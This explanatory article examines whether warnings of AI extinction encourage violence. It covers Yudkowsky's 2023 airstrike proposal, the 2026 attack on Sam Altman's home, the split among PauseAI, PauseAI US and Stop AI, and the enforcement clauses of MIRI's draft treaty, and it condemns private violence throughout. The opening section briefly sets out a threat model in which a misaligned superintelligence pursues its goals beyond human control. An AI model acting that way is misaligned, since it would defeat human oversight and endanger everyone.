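# Violence and nonviolence in the debate over AI extinction risk

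## What is the argument about violence, and who takes part in it?

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, writers and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. They and their critics disagree about whether this warning encourages violence. The dispute goes back to a March 2023 magazine article that proposed that states enforce an international ban on the largest AI projects, by airstrike if necessary. It intensified in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. People who fear extinction also disagree with one another about protest, law-breaking and how harshly to speak of the people who build AI.

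### The extinction claim

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Campaigners also speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morgan (2026), in the magazine UnHerd, defines as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. The usual argument for danger is that a superintelligent system whose goals departed from human values would still pursue those goals, and people would have little means of stopping it because it would plan better than they did. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine instructed only to make as many paperclips as possible, which it does even if that means eliminating humanity. Others who expect catastrophe worry more about people misusing AI, for instance in war or to spread disease.

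A person's p(doom) is their stated probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the figures range from near zero to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, gave his view in the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two positions are hard to compare directly because Yudkowsky's claim assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI, while Hinton's figure allows for the possibility that nobody does within that period. Both are judgements, because there is no record of past cases to derive them from, and well-informed people make very different ones.

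The worry extends well beyond the campaign groups. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry signed the call. About a month later, PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* put the number of signatures at 108,738.

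### The parties

The AI risk community consists of researchers, writers and campaigners who believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction and work to prevent it. Yudkowsky, one of its central figures for two decades, wrote the 2023 TIME article and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI spent years on the theory of controlling very capable systems and now argues for an international halt. Most of the community worked out of public view, in AI laboratories, government offices and think tanks, and some members still doubt that street protest helps. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites the researcher Anton Leicht, who fears that a popular movement would tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters".

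Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded the public campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), a profile for Fortune, Goldman traces the name to a March 2023 open letter from FLI, now the group's largest single funder, that asked AI developers to pause. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to development of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It does not object to existing AI, which it uses to translate its website. PauseAI (2026) describes itself as a federation of local groups and chapters, and it denies wanting a permanent stop.

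PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded and runs it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, the group does public education, lobbying and local organising for a treaty to pause frontier AI. In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the group's leadership. Commenters on the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, quoted one of its reasons, which was that attacking people's character did not fit PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. Several of them thought this defined nonviolence much too broadly.

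Stop AI grew out of an earlier split in PauseAI over breaking the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which means openly and nonviolently breaking laws to press for a change in policy. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI gives a milder account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, saying that its leadership would not let the two men take illegal direct action, so they started a group that would. They founded Stop AI in 2024 to seek a permanent international ban on both AGI and superintelligence, and its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Neither founder is still in the group. Stop AI says it removed both in 2025, whereas Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. The leaders who followed have talked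 less about extinction and more about jobs, surveillance and weapons.

These groups do not see themselves as one movement, though outsiders often treat them as one. Stop AI protesters interrupted a conference of effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much AI safety work, and shouted through an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent scientists to warn of extinction. Stop AI has also criticised Yudkowsky. One of its prominent supporters was Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, who said in 2025 that nobody should be surprised if the AI risk community began to talk of military strikes or targeted killings. Transformer documents these feuds in detail, but it is not a neutral source, because its publisher takes money from FLI.

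The AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the systems under debate, and their leaders have issued some of the starkest warnings about them. Sam Altman of OpenAI once said that a mistake could mean "lights out for all of us". By autumn 2026 heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman has complained that no position pleases everyone. In remarks reported in Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he said that if OpenAI talks too much about precautions, people accuse it of trying to capture its regulators or hold back innovation, and if it talks only of going full speed, they beg it not to kill them all.

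Accelerationists want AI to advance faster and oppose most limits on it. Some political donors have supported similar aims, though not all of them would call themselves accelerationists. In August 2025 a network of campaign committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to back candidates who support a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose those who do not. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of its backers.

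Critics of extinction framing object, for different reasons, to presenting AI chiefly as a threat to everyone's survival rather than to jobs, privacy or the environment. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the industry's talk of apocalypse is hype that misdirects both opposition and regulation. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, urges care in generalising, because groups that ask for regulation or a pause differ from those that want to destroy technology by force.

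### What the word "violence" refers to

People in this debate use "violence" for four different things. One is private violence against people, meaning unlawful attacks by individuals or groups acting without state authority. Most people have this in mind when they ask whether a movement is dangerous, and PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI all condemn it.

Damage to property is harder to classify because dictionaries, laws and activists define violence differently. Just after the attack on Altman's home, a supporter of the AI risk community posted the essay *You can't trust violence* on the forum LessWrong. The essay counts property damage as violence, arguing that fires endanger people whatever the arsonist intends and that a public that sees a movement as violent will not change its mind over a definition. It does not count graffiti, because graffiti involves no force.

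Threats do harm even when no attack follows. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported to police that Kirchner had threatened to kill people at its offices. Nobody attacked the building that day, and members of Stop AI told reporters they knew of no specific threat.

Lawful force is force that a state uses or threatens under public rules, such as an arrest or the military enforcement of a treaty. The TIME article proposed force of this kind. *You can't trust violence* concedes that the article called on the state to use violence, and adds that it is hard to imagine a more legitimate use than saving everyone's life. Some people in the debate apply the word "violence" even to courts. Under PauseAI's announcement of its break with PauseAI US, one commenter recalled that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees,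 which the commenter described as a call for indirect, state violence. Another replied that societies hold trials so that people need not resort to violence themselves. Both agreed that the state backs courts with force, but they disagreed about whether asking for a trial amounts to asking for that force.

Civil disobedience and hunger strikes belong under none of these headings. A protester who sits in a doorway and waits for the police openly breaks a law, but doesn't injure or threaten anyone or destroy anything. Stop AI has also chained doors shut, which is closer to violence because it restricts where other people can go, but is still obstruction rather than attack. A hunger strike physically harms only the striker and usually breaks no law. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days in September 2025, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, while Michaël Trazzi, a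 former AI researcher who cited Gandhi as his model, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. PauseAI and Stop AI both professed nonviolence when they split in 2024 over whether to obey the law.

### Timeline

- **March 2023:** FLI publishes its open letter asking for a pause, and more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts sign. Yudkowsky's article in TIME asks for much more.
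- **May 2023:** Heads of the leading AI companies sign the statement on extinction risk. Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
- **2024:** Kirchner and Reichstadter, out of PauseAI, found Stop AI.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices over the reported threats. Stop AI and PauseAI condemn violence.
- **10 April 2026:** An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home, and police arrest a 20-year-old man. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, so at that point the accusation was still untested in court.
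- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns over the danger, and public attention surges. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, tells supporters to drop everything and spend the next days contacting journalists and politicians and joining protests.

### Questions that people run together

Readers can settle most of the question of what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 by reading the article. Whether warnings of extinction make attacks more likely is a question about cause and effect, and Weiss-Blatt's charge is of this kind. She says of Elmore that "she's never advocating violence", so no quotation from Elmore's speeches could prove or refute the charge.

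Other critics say that anyone who truly believed in the danger would already be bombing AI companies. This is a claim about what the belief commits a person to, and one can examine it without deciding whether the belief is true. *You can't trust violence* answers that terrorism would not work, because it would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder. PauseAI also says that the attacks on Altman and his home went against its aims, but considers it "more to the point" that they were morally wrong.

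Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A warning might be accurate and still raise the chance that an unstable listener attacks someone. In that case, the people who give it have to decide how to speak, which is harder than deciding whether to speak. Violence might advance a cause and still be wrong. A defender of the TIME article can show that it called only for action by states, but its effect on readers is a separate question. If a critic finds that a suspect had read the article, that doesn't show that it called on him to do anything.

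## Was the 2023 proposal for airstrikes on rogue data centres a call for violence?

TIME published Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down" on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which proposed a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. He wrote that more than sixty years had passed between the first idea of artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also argued that nobody would survive a first failure to learn from it.

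### What the article proposed

The plan works through computing power. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), which run together in a cluster. A government that controls the clusters therefore controls the training. Yudkowsky asked governments to take these steps:

1. Shut down all the large GPU clusters and all the large training runs, indefinitely and worldwide, with no exception for governments or militaries.
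2. Set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years as better algorithms let developers do more with less.
3. Make immediate multinational agreements, so that the forbidden work does not move abroad.
4. Track every GPU sold.
5. If intelligence shows that "a country outside the agreement" is building a cluster, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

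In the fifth step he also told governments to be less afraid of "a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium. He would have liked one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

A second passage drew nearly as much criticism. In it, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

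These instructions are all addressed to governments, and none involves readers acting against a building or a person. The airstrike comes last, after a ban exists and a country defies it. But the country in the fifth step never joined the ban, so it has not broken a promise. The passage also leaves out legally important details, such as who decides on the strike, what warning comes first, how big a cluster has to be, and what happens to the people who work there. Even sympathetic readers filled these gaps differently. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum took "rogue datacenter" to mean a site run by a reckless private group, and another pointed out that any such site would still be in some country's territory.

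### How people received it

The article quickly reached a wide public, and within days a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Much of the argument online was about the airstrike. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), Liron Shapira, host of the interview programme Doom Debates, recalled that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others posted at the time that Yudkowsky was calling for violence. Shapira also recalled that Andreessen returned to the theme after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Shapira was speaking from memory and disagrees with Andreessen, so his account is better evidence that the accusation was made than of how it was worded.

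Vice covered the proposal in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* (2023). The headline is harsh but has some basis, since Yudkowsky did rank an AI catastrophe as worse than a nuclear war. The article's opening goes further, claiming that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept developing the technology. He had written that governments should accept a risk of nuclear war, which they would run if they bombed a site in a nuclear-armed country and that country retaliated, but he had not proposed threatening a nuclear attack. The article later quotes the disputed sentences in full, so readers can check the summary against them.

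Vice also made an argument that does not depend on the misreading. It argued that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other's territory, the attack would start a war that might kill billions. Nuclear weapons exist and their effects are known, while the AI that Yudkowsky fears is hypothetical. In Vice's view, asking world leaders to risk nuclear war to prevent such an AI meant inventing a monster and demanding that everyone be equally afraid of it. This objection to the policy is serious for anybody who thinks extinction is unlikely. It doesn't fully fit the proposal, because Yudkowsky hoped that both the United States and China would join the agreement. But he didn't limit the threat to weak countries, and the same problem would arise if Russia stayed outside.

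Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom already worried about AI, disagreed about the proposal. One wrote that a prominent member of the community was now asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, and that people should take more seriously the warnings against doing extreme things just because a quick calculation favours them. Others replied that the proposal described a policy for certain circumstances and did not ask for a strike on any existing data centre, and the first writer amended the comment. Another member thought the plan made sense for somebody who is 99 percent sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like most experts, puts the probability below 20 percent. A LessWrong user feared that the article would fail and that the community would lose its credibility with sympathetic people who still wanted to use AI.

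One forum member tested the article on four friends who had no connection with effective altruism. The first accepted that experts might be right and wanted development slowed drastically. The second also wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought and thought the argument was missing steps. Four friends are not a representative sample of TIME's readers, but the second noticed a real weakness. Yudkowsky gave his conclusion and remedy at length but included little of the reasoning that connects superhuman ability to human extinction. Readers new to the subject therefore read about the airstrike before they had much reason to think that anything could justify one.

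### Clarifications, misquotations and a retraction

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter soon afterwards that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo against it. He said that if a country outside the agreement built a dangerous cluster, the allies should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation. The article's mention of a risk of nuclear exchange referred to this possible retaliation. He thought this was clear to any reader who had not been misled beforehand. A LessWrong member who shared the reply was less sure, because some of the forum's readers seemed to have concluded on their own that he was proposing nuclear first use.

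He also conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance declaring it will strike a non-member is extraordinary. His defenders often leave this out. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan, but argued that a version requiring every country to join voluntarily would have no chance.

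The attack of April 2026 led people to repeat the old quotations, and Yudkowsky addressed them in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He complained that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he did not write, and "nuking datacenters", which he did not propose. He had meant state force to protect a ban that was already working, and "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb". He added that a lone attack on one site would leave all the others running. He says that when he challenges the misquotation, people tell him he pretty much said it. He replies that if the difference is worth lying about, it must be important.

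"Bombing data centres" is a fair paraphrase of the act, since destroying a building by airstrike means bombing it. But the phrase leaves out who would act and under what condition, which is what separates a proposal to governments from encouragement to an arsonist, and it is false when presented as a quotation. Misquotation doesn't prove dishonesty, though it does shift the meaning, usually in the same direction. Even Shapira, a friendly speaker, once gave Yudkowsky's phrase as "up to and including airstrikes on data centers" before stopping to look up the real one.

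A LessWrong reader responded to the 2026 essay by citing an earlier spoken remark by Yudkowsky about nuclear weapons. He had been imagining a world that had already achieved a ban, even against North Korea, and asked how people could get from the present to a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. A reply in the same discussion accused the reader of leaving out Yudkowsky's retraction and reproduced it. In the retraction, Yudkowsky says that he had forgotten the remark and had been speaking off the cuff, trying to picture a surviving world without endorsing a route to it. He says it "wasn't good to say" and writes, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example".

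In the retraction, Yudkowsky also dates the remark to before he had seen how people received his February 2023 interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. He calls the TIME proposal something he made later, so the retraction dates from after 29 March 2023. The programme or event at which he made the remark remains uncertain. It does not appear in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, the record of a session held shortly after the podcast, although that record omits the first fifteen minutes. The session does support his description of his state of mind. He proposed no treaty, and when the hosts asked what OpenAI should do, he said that it should keep its research closed and stop seeking publicity, and that it would then fail and the world would end anyway.

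So Vice misreported the TIME article, and critics who say the article proposed a nuclear strike are wrong. But Yudkowsky had once spoken of nuclear enforcement, and he doesn't mention this in his 2026 essay, where he calls the "nuking" quotation a fabrication. Someone who had read only the essay would think the idea came entirely from his opponents.

### The debate between Shapira and Alioto

A few days after the attack on Altman's home, Shapira invited anyone who thought that people like him had called for violence to debate him. John Alioto, an independent AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted. They agreed that the attack was wrong and that Yudkowsky was not to blame for it, but they disagreed about his words.

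Shapira asked his guest to think of a policy as a tree of possibilities. On the main branch, the major AI powers sign a treaty, nobody dares to build a forbidden data centre, and no one gets hurt. On one unfortunate branch, somebody builds one anyway and refuses to stop, and states bomb it. Shapira accepted that the bombing would be violence, but said it was "actively misleading" to describe the whole policy as a call for violence because of that branch. Any serious proposal for an enforced law includes a possibility of this kind, and he regarded the treaty as the main point of the proposal and the airstrike as a caveat.

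Alioto began by disputing Shapira's estimate of a roughly fifty percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe by 2050, saying that nobody had shown him how to derive such a number. He argued that without it, "because extinction" justifies nothing. Shapira set this aside as a separate question, which was reasonable because a proposal can be mistaken without being a call for violence.

Alioto's objection to the text itself was harder to dismiss. Shapira kept saying that the target would be violating a treaty the world had voted for, and Alioto replied that Yudkowsky hadn't written that. The article has no exception for allies, civilians, or states that never signed. If France stayed out and ran a large cluster in Paris, perhaps only to stream video games, the signatories could bomb Paris. Shapira conceded that if the United States and China alone made a pact and then attacked French or Russian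 sites, it would not be much of an international treaty, and one could fairly call it excessively violent.

Alioto was plainly right about the status of the target. But he went too far when he said that the article lets a single country decide "unilaterally". Yudkowsky did not use that word, and it fits poorly with his demand for multinational agreements. The article doesn't make clear who would decide. Alioto assumed that one government would act alone on an intelligence report, while Shapira assumed something close to a unanimous vote at the United Nations.

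Shapira and Alioto then disagreed about the meaning of "violence". Shapira imagined that world leaders read the article, found it convincing and unanimously adopted the treaty. Alioto still called the 2023 text violent rhetoric, because no treaty existed when Yudkowsky wrote it. Shapira gave the example of a guard who shoots a man planting a bomb at the Hoover Dam, and asked whether a security policy that allows this would count as a call for violence. Alioto said that it would, and that it was justified. He considered a call for airstrikes an appeal for violent action even when the action is lawful and morally right. Shapira replied that one could use the word that way, but called it a "pathological" way to define a call for violence.

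By Alioto's definition, the proposal was a call for violence, but so is a request for armed guards at a dam, which makes the accusation much less damning. His real complaint, which no definition can settle, was that talk of this kind can lead people to condone violence and that some will misunderstand it.

Shapira then asked what Yudkowsky should have written instead. Alioto suggested saying that a broad coalition would be "a strong deterrent". He would also have accepted "sufficient enforcement", and even "military intervention", and he agreed that any of these phrases would make him picture airstrikes as one possibility. Shapira asked whether he objected only to the word "airstrike". Alioto said no, and that he objected to unilateral action and the missing exceptions.

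These objections call for different remedies. Replacing "airstrike" with "strong deterrent" would remove the vivid word but still leave out the exceptions, while adding a careful list of exceptions would keep the vivid word. Alioto seems to have trusted that vaguer language would let a future coalition decide sensibly, though it would also allow that coalition to bomb Paris.

### The same proposal about nuclear tests

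A less contentious example makes it easier to see what each reading gets right. If a columnist called for a worldwide ban on nuclear test explosions, "strictly enforced", hardly anyone would describe this as a call for violence, though strict enforcement might one day involve soldiers. In terms of Shapira's tree, this is because the purpose is to have no explosions, and force is a remote means to it.

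Suppose the columnist adds that if a member state breaks the ban and ignores every warning, the others should be willing to destroy its test site from the air. Readers might think the columnist hawkish, but most would still say that the column was about banning tests. They would agree with Alioto that the last resort is violence, but would find that an odd description of the whole column.

In a third version, which matches the TIME article, the test site belongs to a country that never joined. Here Shapira's comparison with ordinary law-making stops working, because people would normally say that the columnist was advocating preventive strikes on other countries under certain conditions. The force is also no longer really incidental. Yudkowsky's own defence was that a plan which waited for every country to join could not succeed, so the threat against those who stay out is part of what is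 supposed to make the plan work. How often anyone would have to carry out the threat is a guess. Shapira expects hardly ever, because the threat would be believed, but someone who expects several determined holdouts will expect much more violence.

The comparison is imperfect in a way that favours Alioto. A nuclear test site is usually remote and has one purpose, whereas a GPU cluster may be near a city and do harmless work, so the missing words about civilians and verification matter more. Yudkowsky would answer that a nuclear test doesn't threaten to kill everyone on Earth.

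Even in the third version, nobody would think the columnist was urging readers to sabotage a test site or attack a physicist. The same is true of the TIME article. Yudkowsky called for governments to commit to using military force under stated conditions, including against states that had not agreed to anything. Whether such force could be justified is a question about treaties and sovereignty. He did not call for private violence, and if a critic uses the same phrase for state force and private violence, the public can't tell which one Yudkowsky proposed.

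### Was the wording prudent?

Yudkowsky has given several reasons for writing so bluntly. In his 2023 replies he appealed to George Orwell, who thought that governments use vague language to win support for brutal policies without having to justify the harm they do. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who proposes a treaty backed by force should state the harm it could do, so that honest opponents can say it is too great. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* adds that some treaties exist only on paper, and that if he had not mentioned enforcement, critics would have said he had not thought about it. Shapira gave an example of what Yudkowsky was trying to prevent, in which governments congratulate themselves on a ban that carries sanctions worth a billion dollars a year, and a country that hopes to get rich from superintelligence pays and carries on. Alioto agreed that such a penalty would be too weak.

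Yudkowsky's other reason is deterrence. He says wars have started because one side failed to understand what would make the other fight. He cites a historical view that Hitler read Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 as conciliatory, and a similar misunderstanding before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. He argues that if countries would bomb a forbidden cluster, they should say so early and plainly. This is sound advice to governments, but it does less to justify a sentence in a magazine, because in March 2023 there was no alliance, no ban and no adversary who needed the warning. The article had to persuade people who had never heard the argument.

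The sentence drew much of that audience's discussion away from whether Yudkowsky was right about AI and towards whether he wanted to bomb people. One sympathetic commentator, who thought the plan was the only sane one for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs, said he would have asked for the same ban but left out the two most quoted sentences. The bluntness may also have attracted attention, including the question at the White House. Nobody can say how the article would have been received without mentioning airstrikes, so neither side can use its reception to prove its case.

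The phrase "strong deterrent" would have worked less well than its supporters think. Alioto wanted wording that alarmed nobody but still permitted an airstrike. A reader who endorsed it without picturing the airstrike would have agreed to something he had not understood. Orwell objected to this sort of language. Alioto also suggested that Yudkowsky should have used the strong words privately with presidents and their allies. This has the same fault on a larger scale, because voters would bear the risk of war without having been told about it.

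The better criticism is that the article was not explicit enough. Yudkowsky named the most frightening step but left out the steps that would come before it, and his sentence about nuclear risk does not say who would launch the weapons. He has said that TIME gave him one day to write the piece, which may explain the omissions, though he believed at the time that he was wording that part carefully. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is just as frank and much harder to misread. In it, he imagines North Korea stealing chips and building a secret data centre. Diplomats first tell its government that the United States and China are terrified and that it must shut the site down. The site is destroyed, with conventional weapons, only if that fails. A sentence or two like this in 2023 would have made it much harder to claim that he wanted to start a nuclear war, though it would not have satisfied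 people who reject any strike on a country outside the agreement.

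## Does force used by states to enforce a treaty differ from violence by individuals?

Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to bomb a data centre but condemns any private person who attacks one. These positions are consistent only if the two kinds of force differ in a way that matters. He explains the difference in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

### The predictable-and-avoidable argument

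The essay is long and digressive, but its argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine far smarter than humanity would probably kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to build one safely.
2. It would kill people everywhere, whichever country built it.
3. A ban therefore protects people only if it works in every country.
4. A ban that works needs force behind it, because somebody will otherwise ignore it.
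5. Lawful force comes from a few known sources, under rules that people can learn, so they can predict it and avoid it. They can't do this with private violence.
6. Private violence could not stop AI anyway.
7. People who fear extinction should therefore seek a law backed by states and reject private violence.

Yudkowsky supports the second and third premises with a general view about who should regulate what. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, states have to negotiate, because a town that bans data centres is still exposed to a superintelligence built in Iceland.

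The fifth premise has to distinguish an airstrike by a state enforcing a treaty from arson by an individual. Yudkowsky grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, but he argues that people can know beforehand how to avoid lawful force. In a well-run state, people who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them over taxes, and an American has to learn only the rules of one country, state, county and city. A private attacker makes up his own rule and usually tells nobody what it is, and there may be any number of such attackers. Altman could obey every law in California and still not know what would have kept an attacker away from his house. Yudkowsky wants him to fear only the force of law, and to avoid even that by not building superintelligence.

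Yudkowsky admits that a law can be predictable and still terrible. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest can avoid violence by paying, but the law is unjust. Predictability explains why lawful force frightens people less, but it doesn't show that any particular law is right. Yudkowsky needs the first premise to show that the ban is right. A reader who thinks extinction is very unlikely can agree with him about predictability and still oppose the ban.

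### A threat that nobody should have to carry out

In Yudkowsky's example of a secret North Korean data centre, a diplomatic warning comes before the strike. He wants such force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". The rule has to be public before anyone breaks it, and North Korea's leaders have to understand it and believe that the other powers will enforce it. Shutting the site down must also remove the threat of a strike, because a government that expects to be bombed either way has no reason to comply. If these conditions hold, the leaders shut the site down and no strike takes place.

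The threat of force is least reliable against the governments that most need deterring, because a government that expects wealth and power from superintelligence may gladly risk losing a building to get it. One that expects superintelligence to kill its own people has no wish to build it anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, is meant to deter even leaders who wrongly think the technology would benefit them. That takes good intelligence-gathering as well as resolve, since a country that thinks it can hide its site will discount any threat.

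The government can avoid the strike, but the people underneath it may not be able to. Police normally arrest the person who broke the law, whereas an airstrike may kill a technician or a neighbour who had no say in the decision to build. People like these can avoid the bomb only if they hear a warning and are free to leave, so Yudkowsky's own test seems to require a public warning and time to evacuate, neither of which his example includes.

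### Lawless states, orderly rebels and libertarians

One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always punish predictably and that private groups always act as vigilantes. The commenter cited the conflict between Charles I and the English Parliament, arguing that the king violated the accepted rules even though he was head of state, and that Parliament's force was legitimate because it defended those rules. The commenter added that states which keep making exceptions to their own laws commit plenty of capricious violence.

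Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, since he was describing a "high-functioning ideal state" and said that not every actual country is one. Parliament is also a poor model for a lone attacker. It raised taxes and an army and published its ordinances, so people living under it could learn what it demanded. Another reader made a similar point about the American revolutionaries, who declared a government before they fought to defend it. The commenter is right that statehood is only a rough sign of what matters, which is having public rules and being accountable to somebody. An arsonist has neither, so the point does not excuse arson. A great power enforcing a treaty would also fail this test if it bombed on doubtful evidence and exempted itself from the rules.

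Some libertarians see no deep moral difference between a tax collector and a bandit, since both take property under threat. Yudkowsky, who calls himself an old-school libertarian, expects them to scoff at his distinction between state force and individual violence. He answers that most ordinary people do see a moral difference, but he doesn't defend their view. He could have given a better answer on libertarian grounds. Most libertarians permit force against somebody who endangers others without their consent, and a company that might kill everyone on Earth would surely qualify. But a private person could claim the same right of defence. To exclude him, Yudkowsky has to rely on predictability and on the claim that a private attack would not reduce the danger.

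### What MIRI's draft treaty would allow

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the proposal as preliminary, and its writers say they are "not policy experts". According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. The two founders would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus.

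The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²² operations, and nobody could exceed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, so the ban would prohibit training at a scale developers have already reached. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

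Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. A member state may act if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may use cyber operations, seize chips or destroy hardware by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Executive Council then reviews the action.

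These terms fill many of the gaps that Alioto found in the TIME article. The evidence has to point to work on superintelligence, so his imagined cluster in Paris, which only streamed video games, would be hard to treat as a target. But the draft still allows one country to decide alone, as he feared. Article XII lets a single member act on its own reading of the evidence, with review afterwards. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that states would wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

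The review is also weak in the most important cases, because the Council works by consensus and the United States or China could apparently block a finding against its own strike. *Article XII*, in the version on the website of Yudkowsky's book, also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the members, which might embarrass a great power but would not overrule it.

Treaties usually don't spell out how force may be used to enforce them. Scher and colleagues do so partly to deter violations, as Yudkowsky does, and partly because written limits make abuse easier to identify.

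### Countries that never sign

The draft permits force against outsiders, but it doesn't oblige members to enforce the ban against them. MIRI explains that members need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. A member that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it remains a possible target afterwards. Critics object that countries can't hold another country to rules it has refused.

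MIRI would deal with countries outside the coalition mainly through economic measures. It would offer them access to the coalition's supervised computing and help with the costs of membership, and it would ban imports of AI services from those that stayed out. The most important measure would be denying them chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits. If China, the United States and their close allies were all members, an outsider would find it almost impossible to produce modern AI hardware, and its existing stock would wear out, so the coalition would have no reason to bomb most holdouts.

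This reply reduces the number of cases but doesn't justify force in those that remain. To justify it there, supporters compare AI with biological weapons. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly flouted it would expect a response, possibly including military force. The comparison persuades people who already think that superintelligence is that dangerous. But a country training an AI may sincerely believe that it is building something useful, unlike one that builds a plague as a weapon and knows that it kills.

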